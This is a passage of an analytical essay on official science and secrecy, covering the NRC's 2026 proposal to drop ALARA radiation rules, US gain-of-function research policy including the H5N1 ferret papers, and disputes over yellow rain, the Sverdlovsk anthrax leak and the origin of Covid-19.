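There is a scientific case for revision. Cells repair damaged DNA, so slow doses may do less harm than sudden ones. Direct evidence about small doses is also hard to get. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 20.35 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 exposed people, and as many unexposed ones, until they died. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, told E&E News that there is really no evidence of harm at the current limits (*NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard*, 2026). But for the public limit, a study would need so many people that a lack of evidence would be unsurprising even if LNT were correct.

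The practical complaint about ALARA is stronger. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators drove doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same argument. The NRC found that companies generally spend much more than its benchmark to avoid a given dose.

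In July 2026 the NRC published its proposal, in which it disagreed with the president on the scientific question. It found no accepted alternative to the linear model and no scientific consensus on a threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold could not be higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year. The NRC concluded that fixed limits of the kind the order suggested lacked scientific support.

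It nevertheless proposed to replace ALARA in its regulations with duties that would apply at fixed doses. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Operators would not have to reduce doses to the public below 0.025 rem a year. Between that level and the public dose limit, they could argue that a reduction was not worth the cost.

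The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was not lowering its safety standards because the dose limits would not change (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The general limits would stay the same, but the NRC also proposed letting operators apply for higher public limits case by case. The proposal could also affect doses below the limits. Operators now aim to keep the public's dose from a plant's waste water to 0.003 rem a year, a target that grew out of cuts the AEC proposed in 1971. Under the proposal, they would have to act only at 0.025 rem. Under LNT, a lifetime at 0.025 rem a year adds about 9 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 1 at 0.003 rem. The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low, but Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas he was not sure they would stay low without pressure from the regulator.

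### Was the conclusion ordered in advance?

UCS objected that regulatory science must follow evidence and due process, not "the suggestive whims of the executive branch". The NRC's own record best supports this objection. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon LNT and drop ALARA. It answered the complaint that ALARA cost too much by saying that the rule required only reasonable measures. In 2026 the NRC wrote that the rule still required only this but that practice had strayed from it, and that the order gave it an "opportunity" to correct the problem. It justified the urgency by citing an energy emergency and global competition in technologies such as artificial intelligence.

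The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimated them at $9.53 million a year for the industry, or about $100,000 per reactor even if hospitals and other users of radioactive material saved nothing. It said it could not quantify some of the benefits. A new plant can cost more than $30 billion, so a rule that costs this little is unlikely to be holding back construction.

In March 2026 Nieh told reporters that the White House was not pressuring the NRC to take any specific action. The order shows that the president had announced his conclusion before the review began. Yet the NRC rejected the scientific part of that conclusion and published its reasons, which an agency with no independence left would be unlikely to do. How much to spend on avoiding very small risks is a policy question, and a government may change its answer while the science stays the same. Nobody can know whether the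 commissioners would have given up ALARA if the president had not asked them to reconsider it or removed one of their colleagues.

In March the NRC said it was on target to meet the November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Public comments on the radiation proposal closed on 31 August, and the NRC must answer the significant ones. By September the NRC planned to issue the final rule on 17 February 2027, nearly three months late, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On that schedule, ALARA will continue to bind the NRC's licensees until at least early 2027. The timetable also lists a planned rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s.

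The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. Zhang reports that it rewrote its rules in 2025 without asking for public comment, so outsiders had no formal chance to challenge its reasoning. The rules cover the department's own reactors and those that private companies are building in its pilot programme. For these reactors, the department both promotes new designs and authorises them, much as the AEC did.

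In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support commercial licence applications with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the War Department. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule could improve the evidence by supplying measurements from working reactors, which the AEC lacked in 1972. But the NRC will rely partly on tests designed under departments that want the reactors built, and it will need the staff and the freedom to ask for tests they left out.

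## When secrecy is itself a safety measure: gain-of-function research

The operators at Chernobyl and the villagers near Mayak would have been safer if they had known what their government knew. But secrecy can protect people when publishing a true finding could help someone cause harm, as with a reliable method for making a virus spread more easily between people. A government may keep such a method secret to protect the public, but a government with something embarrassing to hide can give the same reason.

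Governments have argued about this most openly over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Many are harmless, such as giving bacteria the gene for human insulin. The disputed ones may make a pathogen more transmissible or deadlier. Virologists do them to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. The altered virus might escape from the laboratory, or somebody might read the paper and make the virus on purpose, and secrecy can reduce only the second risk.

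### The argument for restriction

The argument for restricting a finding fails unless four premises are true: the finding would help attackers, restriction would keep it from them, defenders would lose less from the restriction than the public would gain, and the people making these judgments deserve trust.

A published method could save an attacker years of failed attempts. The main objection is that the attacker would still need trained virologists and a suitable laboratory to make a weapon, and a state that has both could probably find the method itself.

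Restriction keeps the method from attackers only if few people know it and nobody else is about to discover it. But scientists describe their results at conferences and send drafts to colleagues long before they publish. Even a competent rival who hears only that an experiment worked learns that it is worth trying.

Defenders, such as vaccine makers and laboratories that watch for new strains, may need the same details as an attacker. A government can try to share those details only with defenders, but nobody can list in advance every defender who would find them useful.

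Finally, whoever weighs all this must rely on evidence that the public cannot see. Outsiders therefore cannot check the decision, and the people making it often have a stake in it, because they funded the research or expect blame if it goes wrong.

Suppose that publishing a method adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that someone starts a pandemic, but also creates a 2 in 10,000 chance of catching an equally bad natural pandemic early enough to halve the deaths. On average, publication then causes as many deaths as it prevents. If half the potential attackers would get the details anyway, secrecy prevents only half of the added attacks, and publication becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate such small chances to within a factor of ten, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it.

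### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all had caught it from birds, and scientists did not know whether it could spread easily between people. Two teams with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each team altered an H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. The result was a safety finding because it showed that H5N1 had the potential to spread between mammals.

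Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both. The board advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government relayed this request to the journals on 20 December and said it was working on a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented.

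The government would not have acted the same way had the result been the opposite, but it had a good reason, because a report of two failed experiments would be no use to an attacker. The board's choice of what to cut is stronger evidence that it was concerned about misuse. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance staff, the board wanted to keep the alarming conclusion and remove the method.

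On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, to give governments time to discuss them. The pause lasted a year, until forty of the scientists ended it in January 2013 for countries that had dealt with the safety questions, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

### Twelve votes to six

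The World Health Organization held its own meeting in February 2012 and advised full publication. Fouchier presented more data there, and he said publicly that his virus was less deadly and less transmissible than the press had reported. Both teams revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, behind closed doors, to review unpublished data about the virus in the wild and hear a classified security briefing.

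Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that printing a shortened version was no longer realistic, so the board's members had to choose between publication and suppression. The government still had no workable system for sharing the full details with a selected group, and the board called the need for one "critical". The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

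NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both. So the experts disagreed about what the virus did, even though they had the same manuscript and could question its author.

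The board's members also disagreed about the benefit to defenders. The majority expected the results to help scientists judge which wild strains were dangerous and choose strains for vaccines, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be holding back useful health information. The dissenters replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case people relying on the papers would look for the wrong changes, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. On whether secrecy could work, the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably think of similar experiments.

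One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, questioned the process. In a leaked letter, he charged that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in order to get the board to reverse itself, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. NIH rejected the charge, as CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports. (Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.)

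NIH had paid for the research, and officials would probably not have called the board back if it had voted for publication the first time. Both points support Osterholm. But the board had new data and revised papers to consider, a third of its members still voted no on Fouchier's paper, and the government published the dissenters' reasons. Outsiders could not check the field data or the classified briefing, so they had to trust part of the majority's case.

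NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either paper in an attack. That record fits the majority's view, but it would also be the most likely outcome if the dissenters were right and the yearly chance of misuse was small.

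### A licence to publish

The Dutch government had wider powers than the American one because of European export controls, which were written to stop the spread of weapons. These controls cover applied research but exempt basic research. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending the study's details outside the European Union required a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, risking up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the permit in April.

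His employer, Erasmus, went to court over whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, holding that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their own work is basic research. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015, saying there had never been a case to hear because Erasmus had already received its licence, which left the question unsettled.

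Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) interviews Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences. He observes that Fouchier called the work basic research when the licence was at issue but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. But he says that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule during the research, and that officials intervened only when Fouchier wanted to publish. The academy had proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objects that both offices belong to the government and so are not independent.

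### From publication to funding

The American board also thought that governments should deal with such risks early in a project. If a government refuses to fund an experiment, it has no paper to censor and no altered virus to contain. But a refusal, like any early intervention, leaves outsiders little evidence to examine.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function work, and it has changed the rules several times since.

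| Rule | What it covered | Who decided | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible in mammals | NIH and other funders | Ended in December 2017 |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work expected to create a strengthened pathogen capable of causing a pandemic | Funders flagged projects for a review panel in the health department | Replaced |
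| 2024 policy | More pathogens and experiments, including work on extinct viruses | Researchers identified their own projects, then institutions and funders reviewed them | Replaced in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | Funders, under White House guidance | Suspension continues until new guidance and reviews are in place |
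| July 2026 policy | The same outcomes with small changes, for any harmful biological agent | Researchers, institutions and funders, with one federal board for uncertain cases | Issued, with its parts due in stages |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed his order the day before and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline, and by September people who wanted strict limits worried that the administration was backtracking, according to Britschgi (2025). The replacement came more than fourteen months after the order.

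### What counts as dangerous

Fouchier's experiment would have counted under all of these rules. The definitions matter most for research that few people had thought of as gain of function. An example would be a study of which genes help the tuberculosis bacterium survive a common antibiotic, if the work produces bacteria that resist the drug.

The 2017 framework would not cover this study. It applied only to pathogens likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of spreading uncontrollably among people. Tuberculosis usually spreads slowly, and doctors have other drugs for it.

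*Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the White House's 2025 order, lists seven outcomes, including giving an agent resistance to a useful treatment. The study clearly does this. The only question left is whether it "could result in significant societal consequences", a phrase the order does not define. Two officials could answer differently about the same experiment and the same risk. One might say yes because drug-resistant tuberculosis is already a serious problem worldwide, while another might say no because the team works in a secure laboratory with a kind of resistance that doctors already see in patients.

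The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps this structure and adds a distinction. It bans funding for research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if serious consequences could follow. If relevant experts see only a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome, the project goes to the new federal board. The policy doesn't quantify either phrase, so a funder could ban the tuberculosis study, send it to the board or let it proceed.

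The definition also covers dangerous information. The serious consequences the policy aims to prevent may include "an information hazard", so an experiment could count because of what readers could learn from its paper, even if the organism never left the lab. A computer-generated design for a new biological agent could also be dangerous information, yet the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including such designs, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people on the government's lists. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the organism.

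### Funders judging their own projects

For years, critics complained that those funding and conducting gain-of-function research were also judging its risks, and playing them down. NIH both funded the research and oversaw its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

During the 2014 pause, an informal committee of NIH scientists advised on which proposals it covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a report by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know based on released emails, says the committee allowed experiments that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan. Some of the hybrids later made mice with certain human genes sicker than the original virus did. These viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid-19, whose origin is a separate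 dispute. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible, and Peter Daszak, whose organisation held the grant, both told Congress that the work had not met the definition of gain-of-function research. Critics called their testimony false.

The two sides were partly using different definitions. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous, and NIH described the effect on the mice as unexpected. Under the 2025 order, an experiment can count as gain-of-function research if it achieves such an effect, even if no one expected it. Officials who approve a grant can only go by expectations, so NIH's standard was sensible for deciding whether to start an experiment.

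It also made mistakes hard to see. If the mice had stayed healthy, NIH could have cited the result as proof that its forecast was sound. A bad result should then count against the forecast, but NIH treated it as irrelevant to whether the classification was right. The reversed-result test is meant to detect this kind of unequal treatment. One wrong forecast does not show that NIH habitually played down the risk, and outsiders had no way to look for a pattern. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report complaints that reviews under the 2017 framework took place largely in secret and did not cover projects without federal money.

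The 2024 policy fixed only some of this. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for stricter rules, gave it an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Researchers still made the first decision about whether their own proposed projects needed review.

### Officials overruling the reviewers

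In 2025 scientists began to make the opposite complaint, that political appointees were deciding scientific questions and stopping harmless work. Under the order, the NIH institute for infectious diseases had to list projects that might count as dangerous. Its staff removed the projects they judged safe from their list, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately" made an assessment that belonged to others.

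NIH suspended more than 40 awards in July 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, 12 of them under the clause about resistance to treatment. It says that most used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group is not neutral, since it wants the money restored, but it also cites *Washington Post* reporting that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe.

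NIH's leaders treated the staff's judgement that projects were safe as out of order, but they would probably have accepted a longer list if the staff had instead added projects that looked harmless at first. They had a defence, since pausing a harmless study for a few weeks is far less harmful than letting a dangerous one continue. A short pause while someone else checked the list would have been ordinary caution.

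In September 2026, more than a year into the pause, 40 of the projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. After that long, "waiting does little harm" is no longer a good argument for the pause. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, and a delay in finding treatments also has victims, even if nobody can identify them.

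The government is entitled to refuse to fund research it considers too risky, and weighing a possible vaccine against a given danger is partly a political judgment. But how likely a particular tuberculosis experiment is to create that danger is a scientific question, and in 2025 NIH's leaders acted before anyone outside the agency had answered it. The old complaint was a good reason to take the decision away from the funders, but not to stop the work more than a year before setting up the new reviewers.

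The 2026 policy calls its new board an "independent third-party review body". Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the board must publish their names and an annual account of its recommendations, which would be an improvement on the secrecy of the 2017 framework. But the funding agencies set up the board, its members include officials, and the president's office has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed a separate agency to review risky projects before any department funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

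Lipsitch thinks the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that infectious disease experts warn that limiting carefully regulated research could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks. The policy's penalties favour restriction. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose federal money for up to five years, and the board may audit up to a quarter of all declarations that a project is harmless. A researcher who wrongly declares a project risky faces only paperwork and a review that should take about 90 days. Cautious universities will therefore send many studies like the tuberculosis one to the board, which will have to find the few dangerous projects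 among them.

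## Findings that accuse a rival: yellow rain, Sverdlovsk and Covid-19

Governments also want some findings to be widely known. If a rival has used a forbidden weapon or let a dangerous germ escape, saying so can win over allies and justify a larger defence budget. A rewarded finding is one that a government gives money, attention and early release because it shows a rival to be dangerous or guilty, while doubts about the finding get none of these.

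Findings about a rival can become biased even when every analyst is honest. An analyst who reports signs of an attack gets a bigger team and a meeting with the minister, while a colleague who finds an innocent explanation gets neither. After a year, the government may have ten people looking for attacks and nobody looking for other explanations. The same incentive exists whenever a state examines a rival's technology, as when American officials test Chinese AI models.

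Ordinary laboratory error makes this worse. Suppose a test wrongly finds poison in 1 of every 20 clean samples, and a laboratory tests 100 clean leaves. It will get about five false positives. If officials announce only those five results, the public hears of five poisoned leaves. If they first send the five leaves to a second laboratory with the same error rate, the chance that none will test positive again is about 77% (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

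A finding can be true even when a government rewards it. Around 1980 the United States made two accusations against the Soviet Union, and investigation supported only one.

### A leaf from Cambodia

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said in West Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and that there was now physical evidence from South-East Asia. Until then the charge had rested largely on refugees' accounts. The CIA had recruited Hmong villagers in Laos to fight communist forces, and after the Americans left in 1975 the new government attacked those who kept fighting. Tens of thousands of Hmong fled to Thailand. Many said that aircraft had released a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and that vomiting, bleeding and death followed. Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400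 attacks in the region.

The symptoms did not fit any known chemical weapon. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts that Sharon Watson, an army toxicologist, suggested in July 1981 that the poison might be trichothecenes, toxins that moulds produce on grain. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, found three of them in leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia. A 1972 treaty banned toxin weapons, so the finding was evidence of a serious Soviet violation. Haig announced the finding before any other laboratory had confirmed it.

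Nearly all the positive results the government relied on came from Mirocha's laboratory. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, point out that the laboratory had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years. It had therefore handled far larger amounts than the traces it was now looking for, and a little residue on a flask could produce a false positive. The laboratory's highest reading was 143 parts per million of T-2, a trichothecene, in yellow material from Laos. The US Army's chemical laboratory and Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence establishment, tested portions of the same sample and found none, although they could have detected a few parts per million. The Army laboratory went on to test 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and Porton Down tested about 70 samples, including blood and urine. Neither found any trichothecenes,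 nor did Swedish and French defence laboratories.

### Pollen

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton looked at a yellow sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 such samples and found the same.

American officials argued that the pollen was part of the weapon. In November 1982 Watson told reporters that once the liquid had dried, the pollen carried toxin into the lungs, and she called it a "very clever, clever mixture". A manufactured weapon should vary little from one drop to the next, but Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, found that no two spots had the same mix of pollen, even on a single leaf. She also found that the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia.

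Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who doubted the official account, had the spots described to Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, who recognised them as bee faeces. The pollen grains in them were hollow, as they are after a bee digests the contents. In March 1984 the two men and a Thai colleague, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched wild honeybees in Thailand fly up almost out of sight and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. In 1976, villagers in eastern China had mistaken such spots for poison from aircraft until scientists from Nanjing traced them to bees.

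Bees explained the spots but not the deaths, which Meselson and Robinson attribute to disease, explosions and smoke. They think that frightened people connected the deaths with the yellow rain. The early interviews made such mistakes hard to catch. In 1979 an Army medical team spoke only to refugees whom its Hmong interpreters had selected as eyewitnesses, and it used a questionnaire based on the assumption that the attacks had happened.

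From November 1983, a joint State and Defense Department team investigated the reports more rigorously. Over three years in Thailand, it interviewed people a second time and checked their accounts with others from the same places. One man who had reported seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened and had never seen one. In November 1985, the team cabled Washington that the information about the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions.

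The US government never published that judgement, and outsiders learned of it only through the Freedom of Information Act. In 1984 a State Department spokesman said that speculation about natural causes served only "to divert serious attention from the real issues", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government was still repeating the charge to Congress in 1987. If the team had confirmed even one attack, the government would very likely have publicised the finding rather than leaving it in a cable.

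### The case for an attack

According to Tucker, Watson and other officials who worked on the case still stood by their conclusion in 2001. They argued that the toxins had broken down before the Army and Porton ran their tests. A Navy researcher's finding that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week supports that argument. But decay also casts doubt on the positive blood tests, because most of the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. In monkeys, T-2's breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours.

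The officials' best laboratory evidence came from the body of a Cambodian fighter. Mirocha and a second American chemist both found high levels of toxin in his tissues. The toxin was most concentrated in his stomach and gut, which could mean he had eaten mouldy food. Defenders of the officials' claim reply that he could have inhaled droplets and then swallowed them.

The fullest later defence came in 2007 from Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* They sorted evidence from 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents into twelve blocks, then scored each block for reliability and for how well it supported three explanations. Deliberate attack averaged 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons, but that nobody could now say which ones or who had supplied them. In their data,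 refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flights, more than 60 per cent of the time. They also counted 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where bees are not known to make mass defecation flights. Katz disclosed that she was a consultant to the State Department's office on biological weapons.

These arguments are weaker than they look. People hurt in ordinary air raids would also report attacks at the times and places of real battles. Robert Gates told the Senate in 1991, during his confirmation as CIA director, that the agency's charge of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false". The scoring also left out laboratory error, the critics' main explanation for the toxin, and split the rest of their account between natural causes and fabrication. Katz and Singer had tested their method on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law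 and Order*, in which there is always a culprit.

The two sides even disagree about what the tests found. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 Army intelligence report in which 24 of 146 unexposed people tested positive, which would make the blood and urine results worthless. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every unexposed person tested negative. Since both give a total of 146, they may be describing the same people, in which case one side is wrong about whether those people were alleged victims or unexposed. The government has destroyed the samples, so nobody can retest them.

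Haig's charge that the Soviet Union had supplied trichothecene weapons has failed. It is harder to rule out that soldiers sometimes used another chemical besides tear gas. But nobody recovered a shell or rocket containing poison, and hundreds of captured or defecting Vietnamese soldiers told the CIA they knew of no such weapons.

### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. American agencies said spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. The American charge was as useful to Washington as Haig's because it also suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty.

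The tainted-meat account was false, but it fit some of the facts. Livestock in the region had carried anthrax since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them in the gut and 17 on the skin. Meselson, who had discredited the yellow rain charge, and three colleagues thought the visitors had made a "plausible case", though they wanted more evidence.

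Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team there in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, family interviews and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had notes and preserved tissue from the autopsies, and in 1993 they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

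The team then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They chose that week because five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended reserve classes at an army base, starting on Monday 2 April. Of the 66 patients, dead or surviving, whom the team could map, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

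Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of readings during the rest of the month. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.

If infected meat had caused the outbreak, cases would have clustered around shops and families rather than along the path of the wind. Animals should also have died before people, but the earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. They could not say what the staff had been doing or what went wrong. Infection Control Today reports that later accounts, including one by a former Soviet scientist, attribute the release to a faulty filter.

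The false account may have led to avoidable deaths. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. If doctors had known that the wind carried the spores, they could have given the antibiotics to everyone at the ceramics factory in the strip, where 18 of the recorded patients worked. Some victims fell ill more than a month after breathing in the spores, so there was time to protect them.

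The American government accused Moscow over both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, with the same motive, and Moscow denied both accusations. Only the Sverdlovsk accusation held up, so neither the accuser's motive nor the suspect's denial can settle whether such an accusation is true.

### Covid-19

Both accuser and accused have promoted findings that suit them about the origin of Covid-19. Doctors in Wuhan reported the first cases in December 2019. The virus may have passed to people from wild or farmed animals, or it may have infected someone during research, in a laboratory or while collecting samples. Either origin would embarrass China, which had allowed a risky trade in wildlife and ran the laboratories. A laboratory origin suits American politicians who want to hold China responsible, but is less convenient for the American officials who had helped pay for coronavirus research in Wuhan.

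China controlled the evidence from early on. In December 2020 the Associated Press reported, citing leaked documents, that a task force under the Chinese cabinet had to approve any publication on the virus's origins. A joint mission of the World Health Organization (WHO) and China went to Wuhan in early 2021, on terms both had agreed. Its international members did not inspect the laboratories but received verbal assurances about safety from staff there. The joint report still called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later told Danish television that the Chinese side had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

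WHO then appointed a new advisory group of 27 experts. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group concluded that an animal origin is the best supported explanation but is not proven. The strongest evidence comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and the DNA of animals that can catch it, and many early patients with no known link to the market lived near it.

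This evidence has large gaps. Officials closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020, and many of the animals were probably gone before anyone could test them. Doctors may also have found more cases near the market because they had better information from that area. The closest known bat virus matches the human one at 96.8 per cent of its genome, so the two differ at nearly a thousand of about 30,000 genetic letters. American intelligence analysts expect the direct ancestor to match at more than 99 per cent.

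The group could not assess the possibility of a laboratory accident because China refused to provide staff health records, safety audits or details of the research. The lack of evidence from a laboratory means little when nobody may search it. The refusal does not prove guilt either, since a government may refuse because it fears what an inquiry might find, without knowing the answer itself. The American and German governments did not give the group the data behind their own assessments.

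The group may have faced pressure. Members from Chinese, Russian and Cambodian institutes asked for their names to be left off the report, and a fourth member resigned. The report gives no reasons. The remaining 23 restated their conclusion in *COVID's origins* (*Nature*, 2026). According to IPS (2025), critics said the report added almost nothing. *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (University of Sydney, 2025) criticised journalists for giving the laboratory theory too much weight.

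American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. By 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured an animal origin. They had held this view with low confidence in 2021, which in intelligence reports means that the information is thin or doubtful. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence, while the CIA and one other agency were undecided. All agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon.

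In January 2025 the CIA shifted to favouring a laboratory origin, again with low confidence. The review had begun under President Biden and cited no new intelligence, but President Trump's CIA director, who had long favoured the theory, released the result within days of taking office. In April the White House replaced the government's Covid-19 website with a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", less than three weeks before the president restricted gain-of-function research. The page drew heavily on a House subcommittee's report that WHO's experts found to contain no new evidence. The page also said that the virus had a feature not found in nature. The feature usually cited is a furin cleavage site, which helps the virus enter human cells, but the experts note that other coronaviruses have one naturally.

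That same month, China published a white paper declaring that its part of the search was over and that the virus had reached Wuhan on frozen goods from abroad. The experts had found no evidence that the virus arrived this way. Both governments had presented claims as fact without enough evidence to establish them.

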